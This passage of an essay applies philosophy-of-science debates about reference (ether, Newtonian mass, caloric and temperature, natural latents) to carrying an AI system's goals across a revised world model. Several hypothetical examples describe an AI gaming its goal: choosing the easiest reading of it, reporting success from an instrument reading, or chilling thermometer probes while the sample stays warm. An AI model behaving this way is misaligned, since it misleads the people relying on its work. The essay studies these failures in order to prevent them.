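| It carries light waves at a finite speed | Yes |
| It holds the energy of light on the way | Yes |
| It extends through empty space | Yes |
| It is a mechanical medium with moving parts | No |
| It has a state of rest, so that bodies have a speed through it | No |

For Psillos, the core includes carrying light and storing its energy, so he concludes that "ether" referred to the field. Steven French thinks the ether's mechanical nature and molecular constitution were essential to it, and the field has neither. Rivat agrees with French and adds that a core without these properties is too broad, since a background space-time containing photons, the particles of light, might also qualify as the ether.

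French's reading is closer to what the physicists believed. But the table suggests that a designer doesn't have to choose one reading of "ether" for every goal. A goal about how strongly the ether vibrates depends only on properties that the field also has, while a goal about speed through the ether depends on a property that the field lacks.

### Structure without the object

In 1989, John Worrall answered Laudan with a view called *structural realism*, which gives up the ether but keeps the equations. He argued that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, which is why Fresnel's formula is still in use. The idea goes back to Henri Poincaré, who in 1900 was replying to people who thought the succession of discarded theories showed that science had failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poincaré thought that names such as "motion" and "electric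 current" were only images that people substitute for real objects they cannot know, but that the equations express real relations between those objects.

Structure is hard to define. Stanford gives the example of Francis Galton's law of heredity, which says that the parent on each side contributes a quarter of a person's hereditary material, the grandparents on that side together contribute an eighth, and so on. The law still predicts averages for some populations, but geneticists do not think its fractions describe anything important about inheritance. An equation can therefore survive in a later theory without having been right about the structure of the world.

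The mathematician Max Newman found a more general problem in 1928, when he reviewed a book in which Bertrand Russell claimed that people know only the structure of the physical world. To state only a theory's structure, one can replace each theoretical term with "something". Fresnel's theory then becomes roughly "there is something with an amplitude that obeys these equations, and the square of that amplitude gives the brightness." Newman relied on a theorem, quoted in Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough*, that any collection of things has relations among its members with any structure you like, as long as it has the right number of members. A relation in this sense is just a list of which things go with which. So if the theory gets the observations right, the claim that something has the required structure is almost automatically true and adds little beyond how many things exist.

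Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. If we replace all of a theory's terms with "something", only a claim about the number of objects remains, as Newman objected. But if we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between objects, and lack only the objects' identities, we know a good deal.

A map from an old model to a new one can preserve structure and still reverse an AI system's goal. Suppose a system is meant to make a lamp brighter. The lamp has three settings, which the old model ranks by how strongly the ether vibrates. The new model also has three states, which differ in the energy of the field. To preserve structure, the map must match "vibrates more than" with a relation that puts the three new states in order. Both "has more energy than" and "has less energy than" do this. If the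 system may pick any such relation, it can map the brightest setting to the darkest state, which preserves the structure perfectly but leads the system to turn the lamp down.

The remedy is to fix some of the relations before looking for the map. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (2019) discusses Rudolf Carnap's proposal to count only real physical relations that people can experience. De Blanc's map between corridors has a similar safeguard, because it keeps the agent's sensors and actions the same in both models. In the lamp example, the new relation would have to agree with a light meter's readings and the effects of turning the switch, which rules out the reversed map. But a light meter facing the glass cannot distinguish Fresnel's ether from MacCullagh's, because the glass reflects 4% of the light under both, so a map tied only to that reading leaves open whether the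 old "vibration" is now electric or magnetic.

### Choosing before the revision

Stanford's main challenge applies to every attempt to divide a past theory into a good part that survived and a bad part that did not. Once the new theory exists, anyone can find what the old and new theories have in common and call that the good part. To give any confidence in present theories, the method of division must be "prospectively applicable", meaning that people could have used it while the old theory was still accepted.

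Scientists have a poor record of judging which properties a posited entity needs to do its job. Maxwell considered whether anything other than a material medium could hold the energy of light in transit, and decided that nothing could. The biologist August Weismann argued that hereditary material must divide unequally as an embryo grows, because cells with identical material could never become different tissues. But nearly all the cells of the body carry the same genes. Both men were leading experts on what their posited entity had to do and which properties that required.

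Psillos replies that one can find out why a theory succeeds without knowing what will replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Einstein's treatment of Mercury's slowly turning orbit as an example. Newton's theory explained 531 seconds of arc of the turning per century by the pull of the other planets. Einstein could identify that success, and the law of attraction behind it, independently of his own theory. The bright spot also supports Psillos. Fresnel's calculation added up waves from different points and required no assumption about stiffness, and he had not yet concluded that light vibrates sideways. A careful reader in 1819 could have seen that the prediction was evidence for waves but hardly any for an elastic solid.

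It is sometimes possible to separate essential properties from dispensable ones in advance, but expert opinion is an unreliable way to do it. Maxwell, for example, would have counted the material medium as essential. An AI system that has already revised its model can list the properties that the electromagnetic field shares with the ether, but it still needs a rule for deciding which of them its goal was about. If nobody wrote that rule beforehand, the system can choose the easiest reading of its goal, as with gold and platinum.

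### Rivat's test

Rivat's rule for deciding whether a term refers to something does not depend on anyone's opinion of what is essential. Every theory has a range of conditions, such as sizes, speeds and energies, over which its predictions have proved accurate. Under this rule, a term refers to something only if one can specify that thing within this range. Rivat adds this requirement to Psillos's conditions and counts only the part of the core description that belongs to the same range.

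Rivat takes the idea from *effective theories*, which physicists write so as to show where they are likely to fail. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration $g$. Someone who suspected that it breaks down at great heights, but knew nothing of Newton, could write the acceleration at height $z$ as

$$g\left(1 + a_1\frac{z}{z_0} + a_2\frac{z^2}{z_0^2} + \cdots\right)$$

where $z_0$ is an unknown height at which the law fails and the numbers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ stand for whatever the better theory turns out to be. As long as $z$ is much smaller than $z_0$, the extra terms hardly matter. (On Newton's theory $z_0$ is the radius of the Earth, and at ten metres the correction is about three parts in a million.) A description that is accurate near the ground should therefore survive many different discoveries about what happens higher up.

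The ether fails the test because its molecular structure, and the mechanical action by which it supposedly transmitted light, belong to distances too short for any nineteenth-century experiment to reach. Diffraction and interference gave strong evidence of waves at larger distances, and that evidence was the same whichever medium a physicist preferred, so the term "light wave" passes. Rivat argues that physicists could have reached both conclusions at the time, which is what Stanford asked for.

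The test is less independent than it sounds, because Rivat treats the core description as an input. Psillos could supply a less detailed one, such as "whatever carries light waves and holds their energy on the way", and it is not obvious that this reaches beyond the tested range. The verdict on "ether" then depends on which description is chosen, and Psillos and French disagree about that choice. This matters less for a goal, since a designer can write the description out and test each clause. A designer doing this in 1880 would have kept "vibrates at right angles to the beam" and dropped "consists of fine particles".

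A tested range can also have limits that nobody thinks to look for. The wave description works for an ordinary lamp, but in extremely faint light a sensitive screen registers separate flashes, one photon at a time. Fresnel had no reason to list faintness among the conditions that mattered. Rivat advises assuming that a term fails to refer under unexplored conditions until evidence shows otherwise. An AI that applied this advice to a goal about light would stop to check before acting on very dim light.

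### "Increase the ether's vibration at this screen"

Suppose an AI system has this goal while it uses Fresnel's model, and then adopts the modern one. A window stands between the lamp and the screen. Its two surfaces each reflect about 4% of the light, so it lets through about 92%, and removing it makes the screen about 8% brighter. The system would recommend removing the window under either model and expect the same gain.

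The translation fails if the designer defined the vibration as a movement of ether particles, because no such particles exist and every outcome scores zero. It works if the definition is "whatever lights up this screen, measured by the amplitude in Fresnel's formula". The new model has two candidates for this, the electric and the magnetic vibration. In a beam travelling through air they rise and fall together, so using either one gives the same ranking of outcomes and the system does not have to choose.

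The system does have to choose between the electric and magnetic readings if the screen is a polished metal mirror. The incoming and reflected waves overlap in front of the mirror, and at its surface the electric vibration almost vanishes while the magnetic one nearly doubles. In 1890 Otto Wiener placed a very thin photographic film at a slight angle to a mirror. The film darkened in bands where the electric vibration was strongest and stayed clear at the mirror's surface. If the goal was to expose a film, the electric reading is the right one, and MacCullagh's equations would have led the system to put the film in the wrong place.

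The electromagnetic field also carries more than light. A radio transmitter beside the screen would make the field vibrate strongly while the room stayed dark. Fresnel's users had no need to exclude radio waves, because nobody had produced any, so the designer should tie the goal to a sample of lamplight or to what a person can see. The goal then carries over to the new theory.

### "Reduce our speed through the ether"

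A designer who applied Rivat's test to this goal in 1880 would have had reason to hesitate, because no experiment had measured the speed named in the goal. Astronomers had used the apparent movement of the stars over a year to measure how the Earth's velocity changes as it orbits the Sun. But a steady drift of the whole solar system through the ether would have shifted the stars' apparent positions permanently, and nobody could have noticed a shift that never changed.

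Defining the goal as a low instrument reading would have made things worse. Michelson and Morley's apparatus gave a reading close to zero, so the system would have reported near-perfect success without doing anything. In Lorentz's theory, the Earth still moves through the ether, but the apparatus shrinks in a way that makes the reading zero at any speed. A goal about the Earth's speed through the ether is then well defined, but the system can never learn whether an action helps.

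In Einstein's theory no such speed exists, so the goal refers to nothing. The nearest substitutes give different speeds. The Earth moves at 30 kilometres a second relative to the Sun, and the Sun moves at about 370 kilometres a second relative to the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This radiation does not carry light as the ether was supposed to, and slowing down relative to it would not change the speed of light, but a system might still choose it as a replacement because it fills all of space.

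In the phlogiston case, the air in the room was still bad after phlogiston was removed from the model, so the system had to ask what the person wanted. In the ether case, the reason for the goal may disappear too. If an observatory set the goal because it feared that an ether wind would spoil its measurements, Einstein's theory implies that there is no wind and nothing to correct. The system should tell the observatory this and not try to change the Earth's speed.

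## Mass in Newton's and Einstein's physics

Relativity removed the ether from physics but kept mass, along with most of the equations that contain it. Weighing a bag of flour on a balance gives the same answer under either theory. A goal about mass is still hard to carry over from Newton's physics, because relativity has several quantities that match Newton's mass at everyday speeds but differ from one another at very high speeds.

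### Three quantities in place of one

In *La referencia del término de magnitud física "masa"*, Fleisner (2012) finds three ideas of mass in Newton's *Principia*, as the quantity of matter in a body, its resistance to acceleration, and the property that determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The definitions don't guarantee that these have the same value, but experiments showed that they do, so one number could stand for all three. Newtonian physicists also believed that a body's mass does not depend on its motion, that the masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole, and that the total mass of an isolated collection of bodies never changes.

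In special relativity, the energy and momentum of a moving body depend on a factor that grows with its speed $v$:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

The body's energy is $E = \gamma mc^2$ and its momentum is $p = \gamma mv$, where $m$ is its *rest mass*, the mass that someone moving with it would measure. The *relativistic mass* is $\gamma m$. At 0.6 of the speed of light, $\gamma$ is 1.25, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

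Physicists also define a mass for a whole collection of bodies, which they call its invariant mass. This section calls it the *system mass*. If the collection has total energy $E$ and total momentum $p$, its system mass is

$$M = \frac{\sqrt{E^2/c^2 - p^2}}{c}$$

For a single body, $M$ is the rest mass. Two 1 kg bodies moving in opposite directions at 0.6 times the speed of light have a total rest mass of 2 kg. Their momenta cancel, so the system mass is their total energy divided by $c^2$, which is 2.5 kg. If they fly side by side instead, their momenta add up and the system mass is 2 kg, although their relativistic masses still add up to 2.5 kg.

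None of these quantities has every property that Newtonian physicists expected of mass.

| Newtonian principle | Rest masses added up | Relativistic mass | System mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass is the same for every observer | Yes | No | Yes |
| The masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole | Yes | Yes | No |
| The total mass of an isolated collection never changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | No | Yes | No |

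Resistance to acceleration isn't a single quantity either. Formulas in Rivadulla (2004), *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, show that the force needed to accelerate a body is $\gamma^3 m$ times the acceleration along its direction of motion, but only $\gamma m$ times the acceleration across it. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the 1 kg body therefore resists a push from behind like a Newtonian body of 1.95 kg and a push from the side like one of 1.25 kg.

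Under ordinary conditions the differences are tiny. Heating 1 kg of water by 80 degrees takes about 335,000 joules. This raises the system mass by that energy divided by $c^2$, or about 4 trillionths of a kilogram, while the rest masses of the atoms stay the same. Even the electrons in Thomson's tube, which moved at about a tenth of the speed of light, had a relativistic mass only 0.5% above their rest mass.

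### Whether Newton and Einstein meant the same thing

Kuhn used mass as an example of incommensurability. "Newtonian mass is conserved; Einsteinian is convertible with energy," he wrote, and he thought the two were different quantities even at low speeds, where they can be measured in the same way. Textbooks also speak of conversion, and one quoted in *The Most Famous Equation* (2001) calls mass and energy "two forms of the same thing". But whether mass is conserved in relativity depends on the definition of mass. Suppose the two 1 kg bodies fly towards each other, collide and stick together in a motionless lump. The sum of the rest masses rises from 2 kg to 2.5 kg, but the total relativistic mass and the system mass are 2.5 kg both before and after the collision.

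Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that Kuhn's argument requires the possible referents of a term to be packed closely together, so that a small change in theory moves the term from one to the next. If they are far apart, a theory can be somewhat wrong about a thing and still refer to it, because no other possible referent fits nearly as well. Norton's example is counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, since there can't be 10.2. Similarly, Newton's theory and Einstein's give the Moon almost exactly the same mass, and Norton thinks this is enough to show that both refer to the same property.

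This reply works well for the Moon but less well for mass in general. Rest mass, relativistic mass and system mass are almost equal for the Moon, so we can't tell from the agreement which of them Newton's word referred to. Mass seems to be one of the cases in which the possible referents are close together.

### Field's partial denotation

In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which relativistic quantity Newton meant. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. He also held that a body's mass does not change with its speed, which is true only of rest mass. Field saw no basis for ranking one of these beliefs above the other, and concluded that Newton's word *partially denoted* both quantities and fully denoted neither. (He did not treat system mass as a separate candidate.)

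On this account, Newton could still say true things. In *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, Weber explains Field's method of reading a sentence once for each candidate referent. The sentence is true if it is true on every reading, and it has no definite truth value if the readings disagree.

| Sentence | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth has less mass than the Sun. | True | True | True |
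| Momentum is mass times velocity. | False | True | Indeterminate |
| Mass does not depend on speed. | True | False | Indeterminate |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass does not depend on speed. | False | False | False |

Newton's two principles are therefore false when taken together, although neither is definitely false by itself.

Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives an older example. Before Newton, people said that one thing was "heavier than" another without distinguishing mass from weight. If a rock on the Moon has more mass but less weight than a rock on Earth, there is no fact about whether it is heavier in their sense. Newton separated mass from weight, and Einstein's theory then separated two kinds of mass. Field thinks future physicists may draw distinctions that nobody can draw yet.

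In 1977, John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field that there is strong evidence that Newton's "mass" denoted rest mass. They also denied that the word is ambiguous in modern physics. Rivadulla agrees, and cites the physicist Lev Okun, who wrote that "there is only one mass in physics", the one that is the same for all observers. In a 1948 letter, Einstein also advised against using relativistic mass, saying that it has no clear definition. Petkov disagrees in *On Relativistic Mass*, and complains that physicists have had to endure three decades of campaigning against the concept.

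Physicists' current preference is weak evidence of what Newton meant. Earman and Fine's conclusion is better supported by Newton's belief that a body's mass belongs to the body itself and does not depend on who is measuring it. For a single body, this makes rest mass the best candidate. But it doesn't determine how to find the mass of a collection, because the sum of the rest masses and the system mass are both the same for every observer. The sum also depends on what counts as a part. The rest masses of the atoms in a kilogram of water add up to very nearly a kilogram, but those of its quarks and electrons add up to only about 1% of that. Nearly all the rest is the energy of the quarks and the forces between them.

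Christina McLeish objects that Field's rule, which requires a sentence to be true on every reading, is too strict because it counts very little of what past scientists said as true. Weber reports that her version adds a reading on which the term refers to nothing, which allows "dephlogisticated air does not exist" to be true in one sense. It also counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one reading. Both of Newton's principles are then true, but their combination is still false because no single reading makes both true.

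The looser rule also has problems. Weber warns that almost any discarded term might partially refer to something under it, which would make reference mean very little. Landig (2014), in *Partial Reference, Scientific Realism and Possible Worlds*, argues that McLeish cannot separate the descriptions that fix what a term refers to from those that people merely associate with it. Past theories would then be true automatically, before anyone had checked them against the world. Thorsteinsson calls the resulting account "deeply confused". These objections are serious, but McLeish's complaint about Field still has force, and it matters more when a system needs the candidates to rank its options.

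### "Put as much mass as possible in this container"

Suppose an AI system has this goal while it uses Newton's physics, and the container holds one litre. The system would fill it with osmium, the densest element, which gives about 22.6 kg, twice as much as lead. If the system then adopts Einstein's physics, osmium still ranks above lead under every candidate meaning of "mass". Cold osmium also ranks above hot osmium under every candidate, because heating it by 100 degrees makes it expand so that about 35 grams less would fit, while the added heat contributes only about 3 billionths of a gram.

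The candidates start to disagree when the system considers other ways to raise its score.

| Action | Rest masses of the atoms | Relativistic mass | System mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace lead with osmium | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Heat the contents of the sealed container | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Run a nuclear reaction that releases energy, with nothing escaping | Falls | No change | No change |
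| Move the observer past the container at 0.6 of the speed of light | No change | Rises by a quarter | No change |

The last action would improve the score without anyone touching the container. A designer can prevent this by specifying that the observer stays at rest relative to the container. The contents then have no overall momentum, so their total relativistic mass equals their system mass, which leaves only two candidates.

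Maximizing rest mass and maximizing system mass can require opposite choices. Suppose an AI must choose between a 1 kg lump at rest and two 0.45 kg pieces circulating in opposite directions inside a container at 0.6 of the speed of light. The rest masses of the moving pieces add up to 0.9 kg, but their system mass is 1.125 kg because it includes their kinetic energy, which equals the energy released by nearly five million tonnes of TNT. The AI should choose the lump if its goal is about rest mass and the moving pieces if its goal is about system mass.

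### How to act on an ambiguous goal

A cautious system could act only where all the candidates agree, which applies Field's test for truth to actions. It would replace the lead with osmium but would not replace the lump with the moving pieces. The drawback is that it couldn't rank the lump against the moving pieces. McLeish complained that Field's rule recognises too few truths, and for a goal the same rule may leave too many choices unsettled. A single bad candidate could stop the system from acting. If the list included McLeish's reading on which "mass" refers to nothing, every outcome would score zero on that reading, so no action would improve the score on every candidate.

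Agreement among the candidates is also only as reliable as the list of candidates. A quantity that physicists have not yet discovered might give a different ranking of the options, as Field's history of "heavier than" suggests. An option can also score well on every candidate and still be one that no person would accept, such as crushing matter to the density of a neutron star to get more of it into the litre.

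McLeish's looser rule would be a worse guide to action. If a change only had to be better under one candidate, replacing the lump with the moving pieces would count as an improvement because it raises the system mass, and changing back would also count because it raises the total rest mass. The AI system could switch between them forever and record each switch as progress.

Another possibility is to give each candidate a probability and maximise the average score. This always produces a ranking. Suppose the system gives rest mass a probability of 80% and system mass 20%. The lump scores 1, and the moving pieces score

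$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 1.125 = 0.945$$

so the system keeps the lump. But at 0.8 of the speed of light the pieces have a system mass of 1.5 kg, their average score is 1.02, and the system chooses them instead. Lowering the probability of system mass only delays the change. At 1%, the pieces win once they reach 99.7% of the speed of light. System mass has no upper limit as the speed increases, so a candidate that is almost certainly wrong can end up deciding what the system does.

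It is also unclear what the probabilities would measure. Field denies that there is a hidden fact about what an indeterminate word stood for, and contrasts this case with the interior of a black hole, where there may be a fact that nobody can discover. The probabilities make more sense as a forecast of what the people who set the goal would say if asked. Even then, averaging is possible here only because both candidates are measured in kilograms. In the phlogiston case, there is no obvious way to average a quantity of oxygen with a quantity of carbon dioxide.

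The system could instead pick one candidate and keep to it. Earman and Fine's argument would favour rest mass, and the designer would have to add that the parts are atoms. This is simple and prevents the system from filling the container with fast-moving matter. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that the imprecision of theoretical definitions does not normally matter, because it does not make reference indeterminate. The choice between candidates can also matter little. If two candidates' scores differ by at most one part in a million for every available option, then the best option on one candidate, when scored on the other, is at most about two parts in a million below the other's best.

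Picking one candidate is riskier when the options are less ordinary, because the choice may be badly wrong and the system has no way to notice. If the system makes the choice itself, it can also pick whichever candidate is easiest to satisfy. A single choice may not suit every use of the word, even within one instruction. Suppose the instruction is to load as much mass as possible onto a shelf without exceeding the mass the shelf can bear. The person may want atoms of metal, for which rest mass is the better measure, but the load on the shelf depends on the system mass. Kitcher allowed for this by letting different uses of one word refer to different things.

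Finally, the system could ask people what the mass is for, which would not require explaining relativity. A shipowner might want ballast, while a foundry might want metal to melt down. People can also reject both options, which the other rules don't allow, and almost anyone would do so on learning that one option stores as much energy as a large nuclear weapon. However, their answer may depend on how the system describes the options. Asking also delays the work and takes people's time, so it isn't worthwhile when only 4 trillionths of a kilogram is at stake.

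A sensible combination is for the system to use rest mass for routine work and ask whenever the candidates differ by more than a margin people have set. With a margin of one part in a million, it would not ask about moving contents until they reached about 420 kilometres a second, or about heated contents until each kilogram had gained as much energy as burning two tonnes of petrol releases. Nothing in a warehouse would reach either limit.

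This arrangement works only after the system knows about the candidates, and a designer in 1880 could not have listed them. The designer could have limited the goal to conditions in which people had already weighed things. Weber makes a similar proposal about the early geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose general claims about genes were true of fruit flies and similar organisms but not of bacteria. Weber reads Morgan's claims as being about the organisms they fit, and leaves open how to treat terms in physics. This limit would have let the system fill the container with cold osmium, but would have required it to stop and ask before accelerating any of the osmium to an untested speed.

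## Caloric and temperature

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, many physicists explained heat by *caloric*, an invisible fluid that warmed bodies as it flowed into them. They measured the warming with thermometers. Caloric later disappeared, much as phlogiston had, but physicists kept the word "temperature" and their thermometers. "Caloric" and "temperature" belonged to the same theory, so its failure alone can't explain why only one word survived. A theorem from 2025 may explain why.

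### The fluid of heat

In the theory that Schurz and Votsis describe, caloric flowed from warmer bodies to colder ones. Its particles repelled one another, so a body expanded as it took in more caloric. Joseph Black noticed that ice stays at the same temperature while it melts, even as heat flows into it. He concluded that the incoming heat changed into a "latent" form, which did not affect a thermometer, and came back out when the water froze. This let the theory explain melting while keeping the principle that caloric never appears or disappears. Physicists still speak of latent heat, but they now explain it as the energy needed to break bonds between molecules.

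Many scientists held the theory tentatively. An 1820 dictionary of chemistry, quoted in Norsen's *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (2010), defines caloric as the agent responsible for heat and combustion, and adds that it is "hypothetically regarded as a fluid". On that definition, caloric could have turned out to be a kind of motion. But Maxwell later explained that the word had come to suggest a fluid so strongly that nobody could use it neutrally.

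Friction was the theory's main difficulty. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, reported that rubbing two pieces of metal together produced heat for as long as the rubbing continued, and left the metal's thermal properties unchanged. He argued that a body can't supply a material substance without limit. In the 1840s James Joule measured the work needed to produce a given amount of heat. If a ten-kilogram weight falls about 43 metres and drives paddles in a kilogram of water, the water warms by one degree. The water ends up in the same state as if it had been warmed over a flame, although no caloric has flowed into it.

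### What different thermometers had in common

The first thermometers, from the early 1600s, were glass bulbs of air with long necks standing in water. People built them to measure how warm things feel, but found that the readings often didn't match the feeling. Galileo's friend Sagredo reported in 1615 that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. In 1710 an experimenter blew air at a thermometer with bellows, and the reading did not change, although a draught feels cool. Norsen argues that people formed the concept of temperature by working through such puzzles. They learned that the instrument measured only one of several causes of felt warmth.

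Nobody can point at a temperature the way Priestley could point at the gas in his jar. Norsen concludes that people needed to know some facts before they could form the concept of temperature, such as that air expands when heated and that objects left in contact become equally warm. Later physicists explained these facts but did not overturn them.

Early thermometers could give different numbers for the same temperature. Three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, can each be marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with equal degrees between. In a bath where the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees, so the reading on a water thermometer falls at first.

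The instruments did agree about which bodies had the same temperature and, apart from the water thermometer near freezing, about which of two bodies was hotter. These judgements did not depend on any theory of heat. Norsen points out that supporters and opponents of caloric would have given the same temperatures for the same objects, and that without this agreement they could not have had a real dispute about the cause of heat. The disagreements over numbers also helped physicists choose between instruments. In the 1840s Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures gave similar readings, so he preferred the air thermometers.

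This history bears on the measurement strategy, which fixes a goal by an instrument's reading. In the 1920s, the physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept is just the operations used to measure it. Taken strictly, this means that mercury and water thermometers measure two different quantities, and neither can be wrong. Norsen rejects this view because people could hardly have tried to improve thermometers without some idea of what they were supposed to measure.

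A goal tied to one instrument is also tied to that instrument's defects. A limit of 50 on the water thermometer lets a sample reach almost 70 on the mercury one, and a mercury thermometer is of little use for a limit below −39 °C because the mercury has frozen. It is safer to specify the temperature on which several thermometers agree, each working by a different physical effect. One faulty or doctored instrument then stands out. The designer must also require each thermometer to stay in contact with the sample, and with nothing else, until its reading settles. Otherwise the system could chill the probes and leave the sample warm.

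### From a perfect engine to a fixed constant

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, complained in 1848 that every temperature scale depended on the behaviour of some particular substance. He found an alternative in the work of the French engineer Sadi Carnot. In 1824 Carnot had argued that the efficiency of the best possible heat engine depends only on the temperatures of its boiler and condenser, whatever fluid drives it. Carnot assumed that caloric is conserved, but the result outlived the assumption. In 1854 Kelvin used it to define the ratio of two temperatures. If a perfect engine takes heat $Q_h$ from the boiler and gives up heat $Q_c$ to the condenser, then

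$$\frac{T_h}{T_c} = \frac{Q_h}{Q_c}$$

Kelvin chose this scale because it agreed closely with gas thermometers. The scale he had proposed in 1848 put absolute zero infinitely far down. Norsen thinks Kelvin's scale added little to anyone's understanding of temperature, since Carnot's result supports any number of equally universal scales. That seems too dismissive of a definition that works for every substance, but all these scales do put bodies in the same order. A goal such as "keep it colder than this" therefore means the same thing on all of them, while the meaning of "make it half as hot" depends on the scale.

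The kinetic theory of heat, which physicists widely accepted by the 1860s, identified temperature with the motion of molecules. In a gas of molecules with mass $m$ and speed $v$, the average energy of motion is

$$\left\langle \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \right\rangle = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Maxwell showed that collisions tend to equalise this average when two gases mix, which helps to explain why thermometers work.

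Ludwig Boltzmann's work led to a more general definition. The *entropy* $S$ of a body is $k$ times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. If $E$ is the body's energy and its volume stays fixed, then

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{dS}{dE}$$

Temperature is then the energy needed to raise the entropy by one unit. For a simple gas, this definition gives the kinetic formula, but it also applies to things without molecules, such as radiation. An encyclopedia of 1892 reported two estimates of the temperature of space, 180 Fahrenheit degrees apart, and called the idea meaningless. Physicists now measure the temperature of the radiation that fills space as 2.7 K.

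The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that the older and newer concepts of temperature are incommensurable. He held that Kelvin's concept implies that heat always flows from hotter to colder bodies, while the statistical theory allows rare exceptions. Norsen answers that the two theories differ about a law, not about temperature. Anyone who says heat occasionally flows from a colder body to a hotter one is using "colder" and "hotter" in the old sense.

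The unit of temperature changed as well. Until 2019 the kelvin was 1/273.16 of the temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour exist together. This definition relied on a physical sample, and in 2005 the responsible committee had to specify the water's isotopic composition. Since May 2019 the definition has fixed Boltzmann's constant at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Metrologists chose this value to match the old unit as closely as they could measure, so a limit of 300 K moved by less than a thousandth of a degree.

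### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use two conditions to determine when a latent variable in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. They describe two agents with different models, but the same mathematics applies to one AI system before and after its model is revised.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world, and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. In the example, the parts are two well-separated chunks of gas in a container that has settled to a uniform temperature. Each $X_i$ lists the positions and speeds of all the molecules in its chunk, and $\Lambda$ is the temperature.

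- **Mediation.** The parts are independent given the variable, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Someone who already knows the gas's temperature learns nothing about the molecules in one chunk by examining the other.
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone reveals the variable, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Either chunk is enough to work out the temperature.

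A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature nearly meets both if the chunks are large enough. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and at 300 K their speeds give the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. With only a hundred molecules, the estimate would typically be off by 24 degrees.

The theorem concerns an old model and a new model that make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, $\Lambda_0$ in the old model and $\Lambda_1$ in the new one. The old variable $\Lambda_0$ is guaranteed to be a function of $\Lambda_1$, whatever $\Lambda_1$ is, if and only if $\Lambda_0$ is a natural latent.

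The exact case has a short proof. Suppose that $\Lambda_0$ is redundant, and fix any value $b$ of the new variable. Let $p$ be the probability, given $b$, that the old variable has some value $t$. Redundancy means that $f_1(X_1)$ equals $t$ exactly when $f_2(X_2)$ does. Mediation by the new variable makes these two events independent, so the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities:

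$$p = p \times p$$

The only solutions are 0 and 1, so given $b$, exactly one value of the old variable is certain and the rest are impossible, which means that the new variable determines the old one.

This supplies the map $\phi$ from new states to old ones that de Blanc had to search for in the corridor example. Even if the new model contains far more detail, such as the motion of every molecule, the old temperature will still be a function of its state.

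Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee a translation into every permitted model. The theorem allows the new model to use any latent variable that mediates, and $X_1$ itself mediates, because once the whole state of the first chunk is known, the second chunk gives no further information about it. If the new model uses $X_1$ as its latent variable, the old variable can be a function of it only if the old variable can be determined from the first chunk alone. The same argument with $X_2$ covers the second chunk.

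A model that explained one chunk of gas by memorising another would be very odd, though. Wentworth and Lorell say that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints", so a designer who could rule out such models might need only weaker conditions.

### Approximate natural latents

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same majority.

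One *bit* is the uncertainty about a single fair coin flip. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the approximate theorem, the uncertainty that remains once the bias is known is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Here that limit is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

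*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an online post about an earlier version of the theory, leaves open whether low uncertainty in this sense also means that some function gives the right answer with high probability. It does for a variable with a limited number of values. If $h$ bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is right with probability at least $2^{-h}$, which is 92% for 0.12 bits.

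That figure is an average over the cases the model expects. The two batches have different majorities only about 1.8% of the time, nearly always with coins that are almost fair. If an agent can choose the coin and has a reason to make the majorities differ, it will pick a fair one, and the batches will then disagree about half the time. A translation of a goal can therefore be very reliable in ordinary conditions but poor in the conditions that an optimising system creates.

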